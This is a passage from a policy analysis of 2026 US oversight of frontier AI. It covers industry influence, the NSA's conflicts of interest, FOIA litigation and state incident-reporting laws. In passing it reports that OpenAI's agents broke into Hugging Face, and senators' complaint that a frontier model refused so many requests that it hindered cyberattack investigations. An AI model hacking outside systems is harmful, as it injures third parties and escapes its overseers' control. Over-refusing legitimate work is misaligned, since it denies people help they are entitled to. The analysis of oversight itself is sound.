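Carpenter and Moss's test requires an account of the public interest. A reasonable one is that a review should cover every model that could do serious cyber harm, give testers enough time to find the danger, and delay harmless models no longer than necessary. The table applies this standard to three features of the scheme that could favour some part of the industry.

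| Feature | Who could gain | Evidence of industry action | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A review of up to 30 days, not the 90 in the May draft | Developers of closed frontier models | David Sacks reportedly passed on industry objections before Trump cancelled the signing | Whether 30 days is too short, and why officials chose it |
| An exemption for open-weight models | Open-weight developers, and perhaps companies that sell them chips | Nvidia's chief executive met Trump days before the deadline | What he asked for |
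| No process for reporting incidents to the public | Developers whose unreleased models cause harm | Three developers edited a draft | The draft and their edits |

The evidence of industry action is clearest for the shortened review. But industry was not the only influence, since The Next Web (2026) reports that a struggle between the Commerce Department, national security officials and pro-industry aides also stalled the tougher version. It is also unclear whether the change harmed the public, since Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, considered 90 days a drawback.

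The exemption for open-weight models fits poorly with the claim that the largest AI laboratories captured the framework. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the review focuses on the best products of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and leaves out cheaper competitors. Anthropic had asked for equal rules for all frontier developers. If anyone won this exemption by lobbying, it was more likely a supporter of open models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang is one, and Axios reported that he met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the week before the framework was due. The timing makes his influence plausible but does not prove it.

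The lack of public incident reporting may be the most serious of the three. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier, so both the companies and the officials knew why the public might want such reports. If the July edits show that developers removed a reporting duty from the draft, the case for capture would be strong. If the draft never included one, the officials may have chosen to leave it out themselves. Until someone publishes those edits, the evidence shows industry influence over the framework but not capture.

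### Moves between developers and government

People also carry influence when they change jobs. General Paul Nakasone led the NSA until February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee that June. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, moved the other way in 2024, when he became the institute's head of AI safety.

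Some people have worked for a technology company and the military at the same time. In June 2025 the US Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201. They included OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, and Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, who both kept their company jobs. Anthropic engineers reportedly worked inside the NSA, a customer of the company, in 2026, which would have given them a similarly close view of the agency.

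Carpenter and Moss consider such moves a reason to investigate but not proof of capture. An official who hopes for a job at a company may treat it leniently, and a former official may still have the trust of old colleagues. But evidence of capture has to be a decision the official would otherwise have made differently. For example, Kelly's institute signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day and announced similar terms for both, so the agreements give no sign that she favoured her future employer.

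Agencies need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people have worked for a developer. Banning agencies from hiring them would make officials more independent but less able to tell when a company's claims are wrong. The government would lose less expertise if it instead made former officials wait before lobbying their old agency.

### An agency that uses what it judges

The NSA would have a conflict of interest even if no company lobbied it. Its director sets the threshold for covered frontier models, and the agency has reportedly used one of Anthropic's models for offensive operations. If more organisations had such a model, they could fix some of the security flaws the NSA relies on.

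Suppose a security agency is secretly using 20 software flaws, and a wide release of a new model would lead software makers to find and fix 12 of them within a year. The fixes would make the public safer, but the agency would lose 12 ways into foreign systems. An official could recommend delaying the release because criminals might use the model to find the same flaws before anyone fixed them, and that might be the right decision. But the delay would also protect the agency's tools, and an outsider could not tell which reason had mattered more.

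The conflict can also make an agency more lenient, because an agency that depends on a developer's models has a reason to protect its supplier. In June, some NSA analysts reportedly lost access to Mythos 5 because of the export controls on Anthropic. An agency that feared such a loss might play down a safety problem.

The order limits the NSA's control by making its director consult other officials before setting the threshold. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that officials from several parts of the administration will carry out the reviews. This should help if the other officials can challenge the NSA's technical judgement, but few agencies have comparable expertise. Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsored a bill for civilian-led oversight, argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

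### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government already has a procedure for a similar conflict. Through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials decide whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw an agency has found or keep it secret for use in spying, policing or military operations. ("Equities" means the agencies' competing interests.) The White House published the charter for the process in November 2017. Before that, outsiders knew of it mainly from a redacted document the Electronic Frontier Foundation had obtained by suing the government.

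The charter sets out these steps:

1. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to both the maker and the public submits it, with a recommendation to disclose or withhold it.
2. The secretariat, which the NSA runs, notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with a stake in the flaw have five business days to agree or object. If any object, specialists have seven business days to discuss a compromise.
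4. If they can't agree, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that disputes the result can take it to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, officials aim to tell the maker within seven business days. If it is to withhold, they reconsider the flaw every year.

The board includes civilian departments such as Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, as well as the Defense Department and the CIA. Its members consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage an attacker could do. They weigh these risks against the flaw's intelligence value, and also consider the effect on American companies and foreign relations. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy.

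Some critics think the NSA has too much influence over the process. Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, former White House cybersecurity officials, proposed in 2016 that the Department of Homeland Security run the secretariat, but the 2017 charter left it with the NSA. The PATCH Act, a 2017 bill that did not become law, would have made the Secretary of Homeland Security chair of the board. Other critics think the process discloses too much. Dave Aitel, formerly of the NSA, and Matt Tait, formerly of its British counterpart GCHQ, argued that disclosure deprives intelligence agencies of valuable tools and improves security very little.

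Neither group can easily prove its case from the published figures. The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say whether it had used them first. The first public report on the wider process, for the 2023 fiscal year, listed 39 disclosures, including 10 flaws from earlier years that officials had reconsidered, but omitted the number of flaws the government kept secret.

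AI puts more strain on the process because a model can find flaws faster than officials can discuss them. Suppose an agency uses a model to find 1,000 serious flaws, and the board can settle 10 disputed cases a month. Agencies would probably agree on most of the flaws, but if they disputed even a tenth, the board would need 10 months to settle them.

The charter also lets agreements with private companies restrict what the government discloses. A flaw that a developer reports under a non-disclosure agreement might therefore never go through the usual process, but one that NSA analysts find with the developer's model should still go through it.

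The government has published no equivalent rules for reviewing frontier models. Outsiders know how officials vote on a single Windows flaw, but not how they would settle a dispute over a model that can find thousands. The Next Web suggests that the best argument for this secrecy is that adversaries could learn from a published framework what the government does not check. But it adds that officials could publish who conducts a review and how long it takes without revealing the tests. The equities charter supports that view, because it made the procedure public without identifying any flaw.

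### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

While some agencies were drawing closer to Anthropic in 2026, the Pentagon was trying to cut it off. Anthropic already supplied the Pentagon and wanted its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance put in writing. The Pentagon refused; Axios reported that it considered those limits too vague. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk.

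Mark Warner and five other Democrats called the designation unprecedented for an American company in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) to OpenAI, and sent similar letters to Amazon and xAI. They pointed out that the law reserves the designation for cases where an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system, and they accused Hegseth of trying to intimidate other suppliers that might ask for safeguards. The senators were political opponents of the administration, but anyone can check the legal definition they cited, and a disagreement over contract terms does not obviously meet it.

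The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms and punished the company, so this was not capture by Anthropic. A competitor could in theory have encouraged the punishment. OpenAI had reportedly agreed in principle to a standard of "any lawful use" and stood to win business. But this benefit is not evidence that OpenAI caused the designation, and the senators did not claim that it had.

The dispute began as ordinary bargaining, in which a customer may reject a supplier's conditions and the supplier may refuse to sell without them. If the Pentagon had only ended the contract, Anthropic would have lost one customer. But the designation also applied to other contractors' military work. The Pentagon used its power over those companies to increase the business Anthropic would lose by refusing, which is closer to coercion.

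The Pentagon had a legitimate concern. A commander can't safely depend on software if its supplier may object to a mission already under way, and a contractor that uses the same software could create the same risk. That concern could justify keeping Anthropic's models out of weapons systems, but it is harder to see why it would justify treating the company as a possible saboteur, especially when other agencies were asking for its newest model. One Defense official told Axios that talks with the company were continuing only because "these guys are that good".

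That remark also shows that Anthropic had bargaining power. In mid-April an administration official reported progress in the company's talks with the White House but none in its talks with the Pentagon. At that point the Pentagon was coercing Anthropic, while the rest of the government was bargaining with it fairly normally.

This kind of pressure can weaken oversight even when no company captures an agency. The senators asked OpenAI whether any contract limited its freedom to tell Congress about unlawful use of its models. They also asked whether engineers with security clearances could report misuse to company leaders without clearances. If an engineer inside an agency saw a model being used in breach of the developer's rules but could not tell the chief executive, the company would have no practical way to enforce those rules.

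Companies may also become too cautious. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators warned that American laboratories might be "overcorrecting" in response to the government's opaque decisions. They complained that one frontier model refused so many requests that it hindered investigations of cyberattacks.

### The case for close cooperation

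Many people who worry about industry influence still want agencies to work closely with developers. Warner and the other senators who condemned the Pentagon's conduct also wrote that national security agencies "benefit greatly from close collaboration" with AI companies. Wei and colleagues call industry participation an important part of policymaking. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI made the encryption discoveries of 2026 with models that nobody else had, so the NSA could hardly have learned of the discoveries so early without talking to the companies.

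*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether capture by technology companies is the main danger. It argues that in recent decades these companies have seldom lobbied for rules that block competitors, and that many other groups would try to influence a central AI regulator. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, for example, may want to protect their work from AI. An agency that kept its distance from developers could still come under pressure from these groups, and it would know less about the technology. But the argument deals mainly with companies that seek regulation to keep rivals out. It is less reassuring about companies that try to weaken regulation, which worried Wei and colleagues' experts more.

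Carpenter and Moss's idea of weak capture suggests that a review the industry has influenced may still catch dangerous models, so it is usually better to keep the review and limit the influence. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for AI research, stricter transparency and ethics rules, and better access to policymakers for outside groups. For the 2026 framework, officials could start by publishing a list of the companies they consulted and the changes each one requested.

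An agency's own expertise matters most in privileged briefings, because its staff may be the only people who can question the developer. The NSA's mathematicians can question developers about encryption, while CAISI has to test every kind of model on a small budget. The NSA is therefore much better able to resist a developer's influence, but it also has a much stronger interest in using the models it reviews.

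## What legislatures, courts and the public can check

An agency that understands frontier models and also wants to use them needs someone outside it to judge its decisions. In a widely used definition from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the party may face consequences. Neither publicity nor formal power is enough by itself, because a newspaper that exposes a privileged briefing can't punish anyone for it, and a senator can't ask about a briefing she has never heard of.

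### The intelligence committees

In the United States, the House and Senate intelligence committees have the strongest legal right to information. Under the National Security Act, the heads of intelligence agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. Committee members can question the NSA's director in closed sessions, read classified documents and recommend cuts to the agency's budget.

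This duty covers an operation where the NSA uses a model to enter foreign networks. It less clearly covers a meeting where NSA staff only listened to a developer. If the duty begins when the agency acts on what it heard, the committees could receive a full account of the operation without learning how long the agency had known about the model. The law also lets agencies consider the protection of their sources and methods when deciding how much to report.

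Members who learn about a briefing can say little about it in public. The Senate committee can vote to publish classified information, but if the president objects, the full Senate has to decide. Members of the minority party, including the committee's vice chairman, Mark Warner, also can't normally issue a subpoena by themselves.

On 3 August 2026, Warner and four other Democratic senators turned to a public letter. Senator Gillibrand's office's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) notes that the lead signatory, Kirsten Gillibrand, also sits on the Intelligence Committee. The senators put nine questions to six senior officials, according to the full text from Senator Schiff's office (2026). They wanted to know:

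- what standards officials use to restrict a model, and how they tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger
- which agencies and officials make these decisions, and under what legal authority
- whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking
- how a company can present evidence or appeal
- under what authority officials tell a company to change a model, including under threat of export controls, and how they record such demands
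- how officials will avoid cutting off legitimate users, and whether their actions have pushed customers towards Chinese models.

The question about changes to models was well chosen, because a written record would show whether the changes OpenAI made during its talks with officials over GPT-5.6 were related to safety.

The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* reported that none of the officials immediately responded to reporters' questions, and no later reply to the senators is public. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who had access to it.

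None of the nine questions concerned what developers had told agencies about unreleased models, and the senators did not write to the NSA's director. They also did not mention encryption, although developers had reportedly begun warning the NSA about it that summer. Perhaps nobody had told Warner and Gillibrand about the warnings, or perhaps they knew but could not say so in an unclassified letter.

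### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

The NSA has an inspector general, an internal watchdog with access to the agency's records and staff. The inspector general could find out who attended a briefing, what the developer said and whether the agency later kept a software flaw secret without submitting it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Inspectors general report to the head of their agency and to Congress, often in classified form. They can recommend changes and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, but they can't order policy changes.

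Inspectors general also depend on the president for their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. After this, an inspector general may hesitate to investigate a programme that the White House values.

Staff can also start an inquiry. A 1998 law lets an intelligence agency's employees and contractors report an "urgent concern", such as a serious breach of the law or a false statement to Congress, to the inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If a developer's engineers inside the NSA count as contractors, they could probably use this route to report misuse that they can't discuss with their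 own company. But keeping a briefing secret is not by itself an urgent concern, and no inspector general is known to have examined the briefings of 2026.

### Courts

Judges can overturn an agency's decision only if someone it harmed sues. A privileged briefing rarely leads to such a lawsuit, because the developer agreed to it, the agency wanted it, and a hospital that received a late warning may never learn that an earlier one was possible. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs suspected, but could not show, that the government was intercepting their communications. A hospital suing over a secret briefing would face a similar difficulty. Executive Order 14409 gives nobody enforceable rights, and the government could ask the judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets.

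Restrictions on a model harm identifiable people. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the export control directive of 12 June. Congress has exempted export control decisions from the ordinary law under which courts review agencies' actions, so a company challenging one would have to rely mainly on constitutional arguments. Legion LegalTech, a small company that builds AI software for lawyers, sued the United States over the directive on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the judge little to decide.

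Anthropic had more success against the Pentagon. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled against the "supply chain risk" designation. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that the judge found the Pentagon could point to no credible threat and was retaliating against the company for public criticism during contract negotiations. The judge called the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). So courts will test a national security claim when a company with money and evidence contests it, but a developer that benefits from private access to officials has no reason to bring such a case.

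### The freedom-of-information lawsuit

Anyone can ask an agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and challenge a refusal in court without showing harm. The agency has to justify withholding the records. The judge reviews the refusal afresh, reads the act's exemptions narrowly and can order the agency to hand over records, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in a case against the Justice Department.

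The Freedom of Information Act is of little use for getting records from the NSA. In 2010 the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the agency for records of its dealings with Google, after Google announced that hackers in China had attacked it. The NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any. A federal appeals court upheld this refusal in 2012 because a 1959 law lets the agency keep its activities secret. Someone who asked the NSA for a developer's briefing slides would probably get the same reply.

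On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments for the text of the unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models, its legal basis and the names of the participants. It did not ask for the classified tests, which are harder to obtain. By the end of the month only the cyber director's office had addressed the substance of the request, replying that it needed more than 20 days "due to limited resources", according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026).

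Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and later narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused on 30 October to release anything, despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the 60 withheld pages.

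| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | Classified information, a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, and privileged advice or deliberations |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged advice or deliberations |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, sent between 25 June and 17 September | 46 | Classified information, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

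The claim that the framework contains classified information is surprising because on 3 August a White House official told Axios that the unclassified status of documents "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Either the official spoke imprecisely, or someone classified all or part of the framework afterwards. The general rules on classification allow officials to classify a document after a FOIA request arrives, but only document by document and under senior agency leaders' direction. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the appeals court for Washington, accepts the FOIA exemption for classified information only if officials have classified the information properly. The judge could therefore ask who classified the seven pages, and when.

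The government identified the draft order as the document covering the legal authority for the framework and for Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws. But officials wrote the draft three days after Trump called off the first signing, before either programme existed. If the search was thorough, the four offices may have no finished document explaining that authority. The Justice Department might have one, since its lawyers advised on the draft, but Protect Democracy did not sue that department.

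Even without their contents, the 28 messages add to the evidence on licensing. The government says they identify partners "cleared" for early access, and that the names came from confidential customer lists it had received. This supports Sam Altman's statement to OpenAI's staff that officials were approving customers for the GPT-5.6 preview one by one.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November, but Protect Democracy did get its answer quickly, in 12 weeks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year and that their backlog also reached a record. US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, takes an average of 1,011 days to process a request, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Developers may release several generations of models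 in that time.

### The press

In 2026, reporters told the public more about the government's private dealings with developers than Congress or the courts did, even though reporters can't demand documents or question officials under oath. Unnamed sources disclosed the NSA's use of Mythos Preview, the rough contents of the framework and the request to withhold models from British testers. Publicity may have helped, alongside private lobbying, to reverse the policy on British testers.

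But sources choose what to reveal, and readers usually can't verify what they say. The December report of rejected models, for example, is still unconfirmed. Leaking has also become riskier since April 2025, when the Justice Department withdrew rules that had made it hard for prosecutors to obtain reporters' records in leak investigations.

The public would depend less on leaks if official testers published their results. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), which relies mainly on a Wall Street Journal story, reports that the White House gave this order in June. If that is right, CAISI can still test models, but legislators without clearances can no longer read its findings.

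### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, describes a further obstacle in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The two black boxes are the security agency, which keeps its work secret, and the AI model it uses, because even the model's developers can't fully explain why it produces a particular result. An overseer who gets past the agency's secrecy may still find that nobody inside can explain what the model did.

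Suppose an intelligence committee learns that a model recommended breaking into a foreign network that turned out to belong to a hospital. The agency can show the committee the model's instructions and output, but it may not know why the model chose that target or whether it would make the same mistake again. Closed hearings and security clearances don't solve this problem, so the committee needs people who can test the model.

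An agency that receives a privileged briefing learns a little more about the model, including how often it fails and which safeguards don't work. But the agency then keeps that knowledge secret. The developer also keeps secrets, and FOIA doesn't apply to private companies.

Deeks has suggested that Congress treat the riskiest uses of AI in national security like covert action, which the president must approve and report to the intelligence committees. This would give legislators a definite time to ask questions, though they would still need technical help to judge the answers.

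Establishing who attended a briefing, what the developer claimed and what the agency did next does not require understanding a neural network. Officials can explain the decisions they made, so the opacity of AI is a weaker excuse for leaving questions about a briefing unanswered.

### How much secrecy the government's reasons justify

According to Mitchell, officials have defended the framework's secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document is still evolving. In the lawsuit, the government went further, writing that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It made this claim about both the rules and the names of trusted partners, but the reasons for secrecy are much stronger for some kinds of information than for others.

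The reasons for secrecy are strongest for the tests. A published set of hacking tasks could show attackers which techniques the government fears most. A developer could also train its model to score just below the threshold for a covered frontier model. The tasks would lose their value once the solutions entered models' training data. Some of the framework's critics accept this. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours innovation, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

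The executive order makes the same distinction by requiring a classified process only for the benchmarking. Published rules might show adversaries what the review neglects, but the press has already reported the largest gap, the exemption for open-weight models. FOIA also requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from secret material. The government said it could not separate anything in the seven pages, which is hard to believe because officials had shown the document to staff at several companies. Although the document is still evolving, officials could date each version and publish a new one when the rules change.

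Hiding the rules has already made legislators' work harder. In September, Congress was deciding whether to renew the legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats. A senior official had acknowledged that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" without those protections, but members had to decide without seeing the clearinghouse's terms. Josh Becker, a California state senator, told the court in a declaration supporting Protect Democracy that California's legislature was voting on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

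This was one of the concerns behind the coalition letter to President Trump on 9 September (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The 28 signatories conceded that the government might have to withhold some portions, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure, which Congress needed to write its own rules. They sent copies to the leaders of both parties in both chambers. No reply to them is public either, and the government's refusal seven weeks later went against their request.

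Whether to publish the list of trusted partners is harder to decide. The list would show thieves which organisations hold a powerful model, and some of those organisations may have weak security. Anthropic publicly named only some of the organisations that had Mythos Preview. The government also wants to protect companies' customer lists, which businesses commonly treat as confidential. Neither concern applies to publishing the criteria for choosing partners, or the number of banks, hospitals and software companies among them. That information would let outsiders at least begin to check for the favouritism that Protect Democracy fears.

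The number of refusals would be the easiest fact to release. A statement that officials had asked developers to delay four models in a year would be of almost no use to an attacker. The government already publishes yearly counts of the applications for secret surveillance orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves, modifies and denies, which is a far more sensitive subject. Because there are so few frontier developers, a count of one might reveal the company involved, but officials could give a range. Even a range would help Congress judge how voluntary the scheme is, and it could confirm or refute the report of rejected models.

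A developer's disclosures in a briefing need more protection than the rules for briefings do. Companies would probably share fewer of their worst results if they expected officials to publish them. That is a good reason to withhold a briefing's contents from the public for a time, but not from an intelligence committee, whose members regularly handle more dangerous secrets.

### Information that moves share prices

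A briefing can also contain facts that investors would pay for. An official may learn that a listed developer's next model is far ahead of its rivals, or that the government is about to restrict it. According to the five senators' letter, the share price of a Chinese laboratory under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the June directive against Anthropic. Someone who had known about the directive a day earlier could have made a large profit by buying the laboratory's shares, without owning any part of Anthropic.

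The problem became more direct in November 2026, when Anthropic itself sold shares to the public, as the Associated Press reported. If the reported dates are right, the NSA already knew about the company's encryption research and had asked it to pause, while ordinary buyers did not know. It is uncertain whether those facts would have changed the share price. Under US law, a fact is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

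Several rules limit what companies may disclose selectively and how officials may trade, but none was designed for capability briefings.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Its weakness here |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation Fair Disclosure (2000), under which a company that tells selected investors a material fact must also tell the public | Listed companies | It covers disclosures to brokers, fund managers and shareholders likely to trade, so a company can brief officials without informing the market |
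| Insider trading law, which the STOCK Act of 2012 confirmed applies to officials | Members of Congress, their staff and executive officials | Investigators must prove what the official knew, and the evidence may be classified |
| The criminal law on conflicts of interest | Executive officials | An exemption generally lets officials work on a matter affecting a listed company if they own no more than $15,000 of its shares |
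| Public reports of trades above $1,000 within 45 days | Members of Congress and senior executive officials | Most analysts don't have to file, and the president can keep some intelligence officials' reports secret |

An official could also profit without trading the developer's shares. In 2024 a jury found Matthew Panuwat, a drug company executive, liable for insider trading for using news of his own company's sale to bet on a similar company. The same reasoning might apply to an official who bought a competitor's shares before the government restricted a model, though US securities law might not cover the purchase if those shares traded only abroad. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after December's encryption warning. Federal ethics rules forbid officials to profit from advance knowledge of such a warning, but the rules on reporting trades mainly cover securities, so a sale of Bitcoin might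 not appear in any public report.

No public case involves an official accused of trading on a briefing about an AI model, but a related case arose in health care. Prosecutors charged David Blaszczak, a consultant to hedge funds, with obtaining advance word of Medicare payment decisions from a government employee and passing it to traders. A jury convicted him under fraud laws in 2018, but an appeals court threw out the main convictions in 2022, ruling that an agency's confidential plans for regulation were not property that someone could steal. Prosecutors can still use ordinary insider trading law, but the decision makes it harder to punish people who trade on leaked plans to restrict an AI model.

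The absence of AI cases is weak evidence that nobody has traded on a briefing. An investigator would have to compare officials' trades with briefing dates, and neither the agencies nor the developers publish those dates. An inspector general could make that comparison in private if agencies kept a complete log of who attended each briefing and when.

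## Reporting rules that reach beyond the security agencies

Under several reporting rules, some already law, people outside the security agencies would learn of a dangerous AI capability. To compare these rules with a privileged briefing, it helps to ask who learns about the capability, how soon, what the public eventually sees, and who can act.

### Two proposals from 2024

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) adapts responsible disclosure, the security industry's practice for reporting software flaws, to AI capabilities that could help both attackers and defenders. Under its plan, developers, outside testers and independent researchers would report such capabilities to one coordinating office in the US government. The office would sort the reports and send the important ones to organisations that can reduce the harm. For a capability that helps make biological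 weapons, these organisations might include the health department and companies that make DNA to order.

O'Brien and colleagues considered placing the office in the Commerce, Homeland Security or Energy department, but not in an intelligence agency. They wanted Congress to require developers to report, with deadlines. As precedents, they cited a 2022 law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyber incident, and guidelines that give federal agencies one hour.

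One of their hypothetical examples resembles the later events of 2026. A developer notices partway through training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure, and tells the coordinator. CISA checks the result, alerts the National Security Council and works with other agencies and the developer to find and fix flaws in several industries. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model but can do little damage with it. In 2026 CISA could not at first have followed this plan, because Anthropic had briefed it on Mythos Preview but had not given it the model.

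The plan gives information to people who can act on it, but it does less for public oversight. It aims to give defenders as much time as possible before the public finds out, and the example sets no date for telling the public or Congress. O'Brien and colleagues even counted it as an advantage of Homeland Security that working groups there could meet in private.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers disclose their training methods, computing power and planned training runs only to government bodies, because competitors could exploit that information. Developers would share test results, dangerous capabilities, accidents and near misses more widely, with independent experts and other developers, though a developer would have to file its own reports to receive any.

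Kolt and colleagues would share information about dangerous capabilities more widely, including the ability to break cryptographic systems. If developers had followed this rule in 2026, independent cryptographers would have learned about the encryption findings and could have advised defenders on how urgently to upgrade. Rival developers would also have learned about them, which might have started the kind of search the NSA wanted to prevent.

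Kolt and colleagues left the timing of reports open. Developers might report a fixed number of days before release, or whenever a model passes a capability threshold. Only the threshold rule would cover discoveries made with a model that the developer never releases.

They also wrote that a government recipient should be able to keep secrets, understand the reports, act on them and stay independent. The NSA falls short on independence because it uses the kind of model it would be judging, and CAISI has few staff.

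### The laws of California, New York and the European Union

In July 2025, only China and the European Union required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed their own laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The table compares the two best-known state laws with the European rules.

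| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns? | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state's Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| How soon? | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; risk summaries every three months | Incidents within 72 hours | Incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; a report on each model around its release |
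| What does the public see? | Developers' safety frameworks and a report on each new model | Largely the same | Summaries of safety documents, where the public needs them to assess or reduce risks |
| Who can act? | The state attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million | The state attorney general can seek fines | The AI Office can demand changes, restrict a model or impose fines |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and adds duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are the closest thing in the law to a capability briefing, and are due every three months or on another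 reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

The duty to report incidents under California's SB 53 is narrow. The theft of a model's trained parameters, or a loss of control over a model, counts only if someone is killed or injured. Late amendments limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state concluded that this did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

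In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while officials verify their claims. They call it a critical first step, but in November they still thought California had to ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents.

A newly discovered capability has not yet harmed anyone, so it is not an incident. It might appear in the quarterly summaries, but SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of three dangers: expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and models that escape control. A mathematical method that a human spy could use to break encryption doesn't clearly fit any of them. SB 53 may therefore not have required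 Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to tell California about the encryption findings of 2026, although all three are headquartered there.

Few people could have read such a summary anyway, because the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff who need to know, and the public can't obtain summaries or incident reports through records requests. The law expressly lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the quarterly summaries. CalMatters (2025) noted that the incident reports legislators receive may be redacted to protect trade secrets. From 2027, the office will also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on incidents, without naming the companies.

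SB 53 also has two exceptions for the federal government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, which could include the NSA's use of a model. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A security agency could in principle use a confidentiality clause to stop a developer from reporting to California, though no such case is public.

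New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment, signed in March 2026, brought the law into line with California's, except for a few differences such as a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. New York's original bill set that deadline at 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to CCIA, a technology industry group. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Reports will go to the Department of Financial Services, according to the consultancy KPMG. The department supervises banks and insurers, so it is used to handling companies' secrets. Because the two laws are so similar, New York probably keeps much the same information confidential and has the same gap for capabilities that have not yet caused harm.

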